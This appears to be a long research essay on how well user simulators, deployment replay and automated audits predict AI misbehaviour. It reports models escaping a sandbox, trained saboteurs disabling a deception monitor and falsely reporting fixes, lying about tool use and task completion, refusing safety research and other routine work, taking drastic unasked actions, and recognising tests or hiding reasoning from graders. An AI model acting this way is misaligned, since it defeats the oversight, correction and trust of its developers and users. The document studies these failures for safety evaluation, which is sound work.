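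Detectors may be too strict a test, however. The simulated customers in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* made good training partners, even though a detector might spot them easily. But the search that produced them also relied on real conversations, so neither project supports the idea that agents can find good prompts by introspection.

### Training against a simulator, then meeting people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged simulators by how useful they were for training an assistant. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small assistant with 3 billion parameters, each in conversation with a different simulator. Two AI judges scored every conversation. The starting assistant, the judges and the training method stayed the same, so any difference in the result came from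 the simulator.

All the simulators started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest, a role-play simulator, was told to act as a user with a certain goal. One variant opened with a real user's first message and role-played the rest, and another added personas, such as an impatient user who wants short answers. The fine-tuned simulator was instead trained on the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024.

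Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of fiction or a personal statement. Each participant talked to two assistants side by side for at least five rounds and picked the better reply in each round. The assistant trained against the plain role-play simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the starting assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so the training produced no detectable improvement. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% (54.3% to 61.8%) and beat the role-play-trained one by a similar margin.

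Nobody could have seen this from the training scores. The table shows how many points each assistant gained over the starting one when talking to its own simulator, on the judges' 0-to-100 scale. It also shows how often each assistant beat the starting one with people and on WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests scored by AI judges.

| Simulator used in training | Gain with that simulator (points) | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
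|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 20.0 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 23.5 | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-play with personas | 20.7 | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 21.6 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

All four gained 20 points or a little more, so a company with only its own simulator to go by would have thought the plain role-play simulator worked about as well as the fine-tuned one. *LOGIGEN* exposed the difference by testing each assistant with a simulator it hadn't been trained on. The assistant trained on plain role-play scored 88.5 with its own simulator and 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5 with its own and 88.7 with the role-play one. The test showed this only because one of the simulators had learned from real users.

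Suh and colleagues also enlarged the simulators. Basing the persona version on a newer model with 32 billion parameters raised its WildBench win rate from 61.3% to 63.3%, which is within the margin of error. Fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. Their explanation is that a larger role-playing model is more fluent, which real users often aren't, while a larger fine-tuned model predicts real users' next messages more accurately. This fits SimBench quite well. A larger model has more capacity to represent people, but how it uses that capacity depends on whether it was trained to imitate them or to assist them. The size comparison relied on WildBench, though, and no participants tried the resulting assistants.

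In the experiment behind the 58% figure, the simulator wrote only the user's messages, and separate AI judges supplied the ratings. The experiment is therefore evidence that realistic conversations make better training material, but not that simulated users share real users' preferences. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was concentrated in open-ended work such as creative writing and editing, with no significant difference in mathematics or coding. A company that wanted its models only for AI research might therefore gain little from realistic simulated users.

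### Why models can't teach each other to be people

An agent that needs training data could generate it with another model instead of collecting it from people. Shirley Wu and Arpandeep Khatua, who work on HumanLM, a user simulator from Stanford, spent about a month trying this. Their write-up, *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, gives the example of a Reddit post asking whether social media and politics are ruining people's lives. A model with a basic prompt gave a balanced answer. With a more elaborate prompt, it picked a side, but for much the same reasons every time. Many of the real commenters made fun of the poster.

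They then trained one simulator on 10,000 AI-written responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, with the same algorithm and computing budget. The reward, which measured how similar in meaning the simulator's answers were to the examples, rose steadily on the AI-written data but barely moved on the real data.

To find out why, Wu and Khatua measured how predictable each kind of text was to a third model, Qwen3-8B. Text from GPT-4o-mini was about as predictable to Qwen as Qwen's own output, while human text was less predictable and varied much more. So a simulator that learns from another model is mostly learning to write as models do. The rising reward is therefore worrying for a company relying on AI labour, because an agent could read its results correctly and report progress when the simulator was mostly learning to write like a model.

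The flat line on the real data also shows that real data isn't enough if the training method can't learn from it. The HumanLM project did switch to real data, but one of its models scored 46.9, the lowest of the 31 that Zhou and colleagues tested. That model had learned to express opinions, which is a different task from playing a customer who wants to change a booking.

### Passing for human, and being useful

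Fine-tuned simulators improved considerably in the second half of 2026. In *TRACER* (2026), human annotators saw one real and one simulated conversation and tried to pick the real one. They were right over 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, 61.8% of the time when a fine-tuned simulator did, and 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, when the paper's own model did.

Zerhoudi and colleagues got a similar result when they changed their loop to train the simulator's weights on real messages instead of editing its prompt. The classifier's AUC fell to 0.45, so it could no longer distinguish simulated messages from real ones. The simulator had only 3 billion parameters.

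Fine-tuning made the simulator more accurate as well as more lifelike. On the harder set of conversations, real users' queries to a search engine found nothing relevant 86% of the time. On those same turns, the default simulator's queries found something 57% of the time and the fine-tuned simulator's 14% of the time. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the search engine scored 0.02 with real users, 0.15 with the default simulator and 0.03 with the fine-tuned one. A developer who required a score of 0.05 to launch would have wrongly launched after testing with the default simulator, but not after testing with the fine-tuned one. The "real" messages came from the organisers of a search benchmark, not from the logs of a working product. On an easier set of conversations, none of the simulators showed a detectable bias.

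A simulator that seems human isn't necessarily accurate in this way. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study to score simulators on how human they seemed and on whether agents succeeded and failed with them as they did with people. The two rankings differed, partly because fine-tuned simulators tend to stray from their task. All four that Zhou and colleagues tested scored below the best general-purpose models, and agents succeeded less often with them than with people, apparently because the simulated customers didn't follow their instructions.

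Gul and colleagues tried to fix this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on the users' side of WildChat. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for conveying its whole goal while still fooling a detector. Their model, UserLM-2.0, passed the naturalness test 71.8% of the time, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To count as valid, a conversation also had to cover at least 80% of the goal, end properly and avoid crude errors. By that standard, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 6.7% of Sol's and 80.2% of the real ones. A hundred valid conversations cost about $0.11 with UserLM-2.0 and $205 with Sol.

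The gap is still wide for complicated requests. When a goal had seven parts, 13% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 82% of real ones. The naturalness test is also lenient, since passing requires only one of three detectors to misclassify the simulated user as real. A detector trained specifically to catch UserLM-2.0 put the average probability that its conversations were real at 9%, compared with 25% for the version before reinforcement learning.

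### Can AI research labour improve the simulator?

The case for adequacy depends on AI agents being able to improve simulators, and the evidence that they can do the technical work is encouraging. Fine-tuning a small model is the kind of well-defined task that agents already do well, and it produced larger gains than several generations of general model progress had. A leading AI company could probably build a much better simulator than any described here, because it has far more logs than WildChat contains and could fine-tune a model many times larger than 32 billion parameters.

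All of these gains came from matching real people's messages, and removing that target made simulators less realistic. Gul and colleagues tried several versions of the earlier suggestion that agents could adjust a simulator until a grader could no longer tell it from a person. Their fine-tuned model passed the naturalness test 68.2% of the time before reinforcement learning. The pass rate fell to 42.0% with no reward for naturalness, 24.5% when an AI judge compared the model's conversations with real ones, and 14.0% when an AI judge rated how natural it sounded. It fell to 11.3% with a detector trained once and then frozen, because the simulator learned to write messages within a narrow range of lengths that fooled the detector. Realism was preserved only when they kept retraining the detector on real conversations and new simulated ones.

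So the agents would need real conversations, and in an internal-only takeoff those would come from older models. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant it talks to changes. They fine-tuned a second simulator on WildChat conversations from a different period with different assistants, and used it only for testing. The assistant trained with simulated users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still did best with this second simulator, scoring 82.8, while the best assistant trained with role-played users scored 76.8. The way people type to chatbots may therefore change slowly enough for old logs to stay useful for some time.

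A comparison between two models can still be valid if errors affect both alike. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reports that Kirk and colleagues found similar slopes for participants and their simulated twins, meaning that a change had about the same effect on both. Seshadri and colleagues' results make this less reassuring, because an error that differs between groups of users could also differ between models that appeal to different groups.

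Simulated users are weakest at standing in for people who hand work over to agents. WildChat contains only chats, with no files, tools or jobs that run overnight, and Gul and colleagues say the lack of varied data on people working with agents makes them harder to simulate. AI companies have more of this data from their own products, but they can't learn from those logs how closely people would check the work of a much stronger model. Someone who has seen an agent get fifty spreadsheets right may not open the next one, even if they would have read it line by line after seeing the agent make mistakes.

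## How well do simulations built on real traffic predict behaviour after release?

A developer with records of real conversations can replay them to a new model, which avoids the hardest part of a simulation, inventing what users say. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what the models did after release. Their study is the best test so far of a simulation's predictions.

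### How the replay works

The researchers sampled messages that users had sent to the current model, kept the conversation up to each message, and had the new model write the next reply. For example, GPT-5.4 might answer a message that a line cook had sent to GPT-5.2 about his food truck. A grader running on GPT-5 Thinking checked each reply for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with a violent crime, and nine were signs of misalignment, such as lying about what a tool had returned. After the new model's release, the same grader checked its replies to users, and the researchers compared the failure rates with those from the simulation.

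The cook never sees the new model's reply, so the developer can't learn how he would have reacted to it. Replay can estimate failure rates and uncover new failures, but it doesn't show which replies users prefer. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns of the conversation didn't noticeably improve the failure-rate estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts, API traffic, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4 they registered forecasts before the release, improved the simulation, and registered new ones on 20 April 2026. The model was already public by then,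 but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

### Better at direction than at size

A developer deciding whether to launch a model mostly wants to know which failures will become more common. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that earlier models had failed on, was right in 7 (54%). Replay's one mistake was on sexual content, where it predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce a third less than GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2 produced two-thirds more.

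The lead shrinks to 20 against 16 out of 27 when smaller changes are included, though some of those are probably noise. Thirteen cases is also a small sample, and they come from only three model changes, so a generally laxer model could shift several categories at once.

Forecasting the size of a rate is harder, because a bias shared by both models no longer cancels out. OpenAI puts the median error at 1.5-fold, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some failures are about a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any sensible forecast would correlate well with the real rates.

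A more informative test is whether replay predicts better than assuming the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that it would for GPT-5.4. They scored each forecast by how likely it made the number of failures they later observed. Replay scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure but not on average (p = 0.66). The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for three kinds of failure where replay came closer than the old rate and three where it was further off.

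| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It missed a 2.5-fold rise in replies that encouraged emotional dependence, one of the listed categories closest to what went wrong with GPT-4o.

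Replay predicted the rate after release better than the old rate did for 8 of the 11 failures whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. That is mildly encouraging for a takeoff, in which each model would differ more from the one before, but the old conversations would also be a poorer guide to how people used the new model.

Replay's size forecasts were also more accurate than those based on the difficult prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). But the researchers corrected a mistake in the prompt-based forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and they caution against treating this result as confirmed.

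### Calculator hacking

Replay's largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so replay predicted a steep fall, but the rate roughly tripled.

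To find out where such errors came from, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Let R be its real failure rate, S_own the simulated rate on those conversations, and S_old the simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the only one available before release. Then

S_old / R = (S_own / R) × (S_old / S_own).

S_own and R use the same model and the same user messages, so if S_own / R differs from 1, the difference must come from the simulated environment, for example from tools that behave differently. S_old and S_own differ only in the conversations, so S_old / S_own measures how much users' requests had shifted between the two models.

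The environment caused most of the large errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to run the model, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when the check was repeated on GPT-5.5, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misalignment. Several of the misalignment errors were still too large to be noise.

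This favours the optimists, because repairing an environment is the kind of engineering that AI agents already do well. But the check requires real traffic from the model in question. If a developer kept its new models internal during takeoff, it could run the check on its last released model and hope that the environment worked equally well for the newest one.

The same grader labelled the simulated and the real replies, so the study tests whether replay predicts the grader's labels. If the grader misses a failure in both, the forecast will look accurate. When checking for misalignment, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there, so the grader may now miss more misalignment.

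Replay can also reveal failures that nobody was tracking. According to Williams and colleagues, an automated audit of GPT-5.1's replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before release. They call this limited evidence because it is one fairly common failure, found in hindsight. OpenAI says that coverage grows with computing power rather than staff effort, as optimists hope, but that these experiments couldn't measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

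### How quickly does real data go out of date?

In an internal-only takeoff, the conversations available for replay would get steadily older. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

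Using chats that were two or three years old reduced predictive accuracy surprisingly little, even though models improved enormously in the meantime. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the old chats even led GPT-5.1 to calculator-hack at about the rate it did in real use, although people had written them long before any model started doing this. An old message can evidently expose a new failure if it gives the model an opportunity to fail in that way.

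The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age, however. WildChat's contributors got free access to the chatbots in return for letting researchers publish their chats, which probably put some people off discussing anything sensitive. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, 3% were just a greeting, and few involved tools. The recent traffic, by contrast, came from the same product and the same sort of users as the real outcomes. These differences must account for some of the gap between 1.75 and 2.44, so age alone may worsen predictions by less than the full gap.

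However, the study checked its forecasts only against ChatGPT conversations without attachments. It left out Codex and business use, where people's requests have probably changed the most. Sheahan and Carroll found that forecasts based on WildChat were much worse for the six failures most closely tied to agents' work, such as misreporting what a tool did or claiming to have finished a task, with errors about 37 times as large. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all the misalignment categories, because those six make up most of the categories, so the direction of the finding is more reliable than its size.

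Two sources of data are too few to show how quickly forecasts worsen between them, but some of the loss may come early. Failure rates typically varied more during a single model's life than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during this time. Williams and colleagues tentatively conclude that replaying only the most recent conversations would have been better than drawing on a longer period.

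They also warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden additions to what a model can do. The releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 were fairly small steps, but the long-running model that OpenAI had to pause in 2026 was a bigger one. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, but a public project's instructions asked for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off outside systems, and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, according to OpenAI.

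OpenAI doesn't say whether replay was among the tests that had failed to predict this kind of behaviour. Replaying older models' work would have caught it only if some of that work had involved a similar barrier and the simulation had let the new model keep trying for an hour. After the incidents, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. Replay is well suited to testing fixes for failures that have already been found.

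### Simulated tools

Replaying a chat takes little more than its text, but an agent's work is harder to replay because the agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests over the network, and each result affects what it does next. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent, so Williams and colleagues used a tool simulator instead.

The study used GPT-5.5 to replay about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex when it ran on GPT-5.4. A separate copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' replies. It could look at the original run, search a database of past tool requests and replies, and use network services with read-only access. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time and report the actual results.

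To test realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge the shared beginning of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance, when it had all of them. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, the rates of misalignment were also similar to those in the real traffic.

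AI agents did part of the work by rewriting the instructions for the tool simulator and the judge over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the judge harder to fool. This is close to the optimists' plan for improving simulators. But the rise from 11.6% to 49.5% measures the value of the records, and Williams and colleagues don't report how much the agents' rewriting added. The experiment suggests that AI labour can turn good records into a convincing simulation, but it gives little reason to think that labour could make up for missing records.

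Later simulations have been somewhat less convincing. The judge picked the simulated ending 42% of the time in July 2026, when OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.6% in September, when it tested GPT-6 Astra. By then the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have been better at spotting fakes. Another possible reason is that the record of the original run helps less when the new model takes a different route from the old one, as Williams and colleagues note. A much stronger model would presumably take a different route more often.

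In an internal-only takeoff, a developer would keep getting fresh records of coding work because its own staff would be using the newest model. Replay has already had a success in this setting, without public users. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of the model, it saw increases similar in size to those predicted. OpenAI cautions that such results are more informative about risks inside the company than about what the public would experience, because employees and the public use the models differently.

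### Does the model notice?

Replayed chats are very hard to tell from real ones. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read complete transcripts and decide whether each was a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every standard evaluation they tried. The standard evaluations were recognisable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions. The researchers also found that GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that somebody was testing its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones, and 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming.

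Models were less suspicious of replayed conversations than of real ones, which is a little odd. A commenter in a web forum discussion of the study suggested that models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. Such surprises happen in both settings, but may be rarer in a replay without simulated tools.

Replayed agent work is less reassuring. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives the comparison with the original traffic little weight, because several models produced it, and prefers the judge's 42.6% as a measure of realism. But Astra and Sol worked on the same tasks, and Astra, the stronger model, was more than three times as likely to show awareness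 of being tested. If that trend continued through a takeoff, replay would lose much of its advantage over standard tests for the models that matter most.

Awareness could also have distorted the main result of that comparison, in which Astra had 34 serious flags for misalignment and Sol had 73. Astra might have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. When OpenAI looked only at tasks in which neither model voiced any suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is fairly good evidence of a real improvement, although it can't rule out suspicions that the models didn't write down.

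### Checks since June 2026

No outside group seems to have replicated the study, and none could do so fully, because only the developer has the private conversations and the real failure rates. Even OpenAI couldn't fairly compare the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 with that model's real failure rates, because it had changed its simulation too much by July. It promised to do better in future. Mowshowitz complains in *GPT-5.6* that changes of method make many of the company's measurements impossible to compare with earlier ones. A company in a fast takeoff would probably change its simulation constantly, and without releases it would have no public failure rates to check the simulation against.

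Outsiders can at least replay WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking look for any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, the automated auditing tool, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This is surprising because Petri invents its conversations and aims them at severe failures such as deception, whereas WildChat is mostly short, ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that either ordinary chats reveal something general about how safe a model is, or Petri's overall score depends mostly on common faults such as made-up facts, but they can't tell which is right. Other developers could help by following OpenAI, which replayed WildChat with its own models and published how far the forecasts were from the real rates.

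## Can automated audits find failures nobody expected?

Replaying old conversations can only put a new model in situations that people have already brought to an older one. An automated audit can generate new situations, so it has a better chance of finding a failure that no user has encountered yet. So far audits have found real failures, but mostly of kinds that somebody had specified in advance.

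### How an audit runs

Anthropic released the auditing tool Petri in October 2025. A Petri audit starts with a seed, an instruction in plain English that describes a situation to set up or a behaviour to look for. A seed for the food-truck example might call for a man with little money who wants praise for a reckless plan. An AI agent called the auditor reads the seed and plans a conversation with the target, the model under test. The auditor writes the target's standing instructions, invents tools for it to use, and then simulates everyone and everything the target deals with, including the cook and his spreadsheet.

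If the target refuses or seems suspicious, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. It can also write the opening words of the target's reply. A separate model, the judge, then scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy and other faults, and people read the worst-scoring transcripts. According to Anthropic, a researcher can test an idea this way with only minutes of hands-on work.

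Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies will trust the results.

### Where the ideas come from

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which expanded the library to 181 seeds, describes how staff write them. They spend most of their time brainstorming possible failures, drawing on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. They turn the promising ideas into rough seeds, try them on a few models, read the transcripts, and rewrite any seed that the auditor handled badly. People therefore choose both the situations in which the auditor improvises and the faults that the judge scores. A company with abundant AI labour could have agents write millions of seeds, but it would have fewer real incidents to draw on if the public never used its newest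 models.

Audits can still turn up surprises about faults already on Anthropic's list, as two findings show. Anthropic knew that models with powerful tools and a lot of freedom sometimes report an employer's wrongdoing to outsiders. When it used Petri to vary the details, some models reported companies even for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. Audits of xAI's Grok 4 showed a pattern of taking drastic steps that nobody had asked for and then misdescribing them when questioned.

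*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives a better example. The researchers used a modified version of Petri to test whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. A judge flagged a few cases of sabotage, but people reviewed a sample and found that all were false alarms. However, the audits showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research, objecting, for example, to making a model less inclined to preserve itself. The researchers then ran into the same problem in their own work, when Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format text for the report. They hadn't set out to find these refusals, although they had chosen some of the research topics because early versions of the models reacted oddly to them.

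Real users supplied the situations in which an audit could have caught calculator hacking. Anthropic has tried to automate the choice of situations with abstractive red-teaming, a method published in March 2026. It searches for categories of user request that reliably make a model depart from its intended character, though the developer still has to define that character.

### Three saboteurs

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audits on five models. Three were copies of a version of Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal systems and were trained to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting test files while claiming to tidy up code. The other two were benign. Anthropic's internal version of Petri ran about 2,100 audits using about 700 seeds. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's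 real audits, had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

He got all five right. He estimated a probability above 97% that each saboteur was trying to harm the company, and below 50% for each benign model. In one transcript, a simulated engineer asks a saboteur to repair a crashing program that monitors AI systems for signs of deception. The model deletes the program's lists of warning signs, so that it can no longer detect anything, and reports that the problem is fixed.

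Without Bowman, the auditing agent would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had found good evidence against the other two, and its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall report left this evidence out. The average scores didn't reveal it either, because all five models, including the benign ones, behaved rather erratically. An average over thousands of transcripts also hides rare events. If 20 transcripts in 2,000 score 1.0 instead of 0.2, the average rises by only 0.008. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and the score for bizarre behaviour was especially useful.

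This fault looks fixable. Agents could report the worst transcripts as well as the averages. Treutlein and colleagues also think the agent would have succeeded alone if the benign models had behaved as well as the public version of Sonnet 4.5. Other limits matter more. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage. A model that sabotaged its work by doing it slightly badly might leave no incriminating transcript. Auditors would have to compare its average performance across many tasks, and Anthropic has not seen its agents make such comparisons well.

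### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a more open-ended test. It uses 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter everybody, others lean towards Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Each behaviour has four versions, which combine two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

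An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, knew that each target model had a planted behaviour and had to work out what it was. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

Giving the agent 50 transcripts from Petri's standard seeds lowered its success rate to 30.9%. Those seeds mostly involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read summaries of the transcripts questioned the target about a third as often, and half of those agents spent their questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. The seeds helped with some behaviours. The agent recognised a model that deferred to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 17 without it. But it recognised a model that withheld information to protect animals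 in 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 without it. The seeds seem to have changed which behaviours the agent looked for without leading it to consider a wider range.

The best tool had a second model write many different fragments of text for the target to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. This supports the optimists' view that AI labour can supply the variety that people lack time to produce. However, on the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained most effectively to keep quiet, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%.

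Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis about a model but hard to come up with the right one. For example, one model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this, but agents wrongly answered that the model was sycophantic. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would presumably do better, but in a takeoff the models under investigation would be stronger too.

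Implanted failures are also ones that somebody thought of. The researchers could describe each behaviour in a sentence, and the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Real failures can be by-products of training that nobody has described, such as the calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. The benchmark gives no credit for finding those, so a run that found only a genuine, unplanted flaw in Llama would count as a failure. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the narrow training used to implant failures may leave clearer traces than a failure that develops more diffusely, so real audits could succeed less often than theirs did.

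### Does effort make audits more realistic?

Evaluation awareness can spoil an audit even when the auditor has chosen the right situation. Because models don't always mention their suspicions, researchers use a measure called the realism win rate. They show a judge model many pairs of transcripts, each containing one audit and one genuine conversation, and ask which is real. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit as the real one. It would be 50% if the two were indistinguishable.

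*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) describes audits that asked Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug so that the code would pass an impossible test, and told it not to alter the test. Normally the auditor made up the code and the tools. When it could copy from a library of real codebases, tool descriptions and standing instructions, the average realism win rate over 50 audits rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often as before, so in this case the unrealistic audits hadn't been misleading.

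The library helped much less when the situation itself looked suspicious. In one scenario, the target learned it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Even with real resources, the win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the seed to make the story more plausible raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the resources to the new seed raised it only to 19.3%.

Realistic messages don't solve the problem either. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an experiment in which the auditor could use a second model, prompted with many real users' messages, to write the user's messages. In sycophancy audits, the win rate for the user's opening message rose from 23% to 47%, almost as high as it could go, but the win rate for whole conversations didn't improve. Unrealistic user behaviour appeared less often in the judge's reasoning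 (7% of the time, down from 21%), but the subject matter and the tidy way the story unfolded still appeared as objections.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tested whether more computing would make audits more realistic. Before each of its turns, their auditor drafts four candidate actions. A copy of the target criticises each draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks the better version. After two rounds, the four resulting drafts compete in a knockout, and the auditor uses the winner in the conversation. In a separate set of coding audits, the researchers ran the target inside a real product, such as Claude Code, with its genuine standing instructions and tool descriptions. The table gives the win rates, with each model acting as its own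 judge.

| Model under test | Ordinary audit | With refinement | Ordinary coding audit | Coding audit inside a real product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. More effort therefore makes audits more realistic, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could still recognise the audit more than nine times in ten. The refinement method also depends on the target model giving honest advice about how to fool it, and a developer couldn't rely on that advice if the model were trying to pass the audit.

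### What realistic audits find

Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computing to run longer ordinary audits, with 235 turns for the auditor instead of 30. The worst conversation from each of these showed more bad behaviour than the refined audits, but was much less realistic. The longer audits would be better for a developer that wants as many examples of misbehaviour as possible, and the refined audits for one that suspects its model of behaving well only in tests.

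Realism also changed the kinds of failure that came up. Ordinary audits usually make the harm obvious, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the realistic versions, the harmful request arrived in the middle of routine work, and Sonnet often went along with it even after noticing the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it hadn't done during long tasks. GPT-5.5 looked better in realistic audits because much of its bad behaviour had been drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, in response to a crude set-up that the realistic audits avoided. These results are the best evidence that using more computing in audits can expose failures they would otherwise miss.

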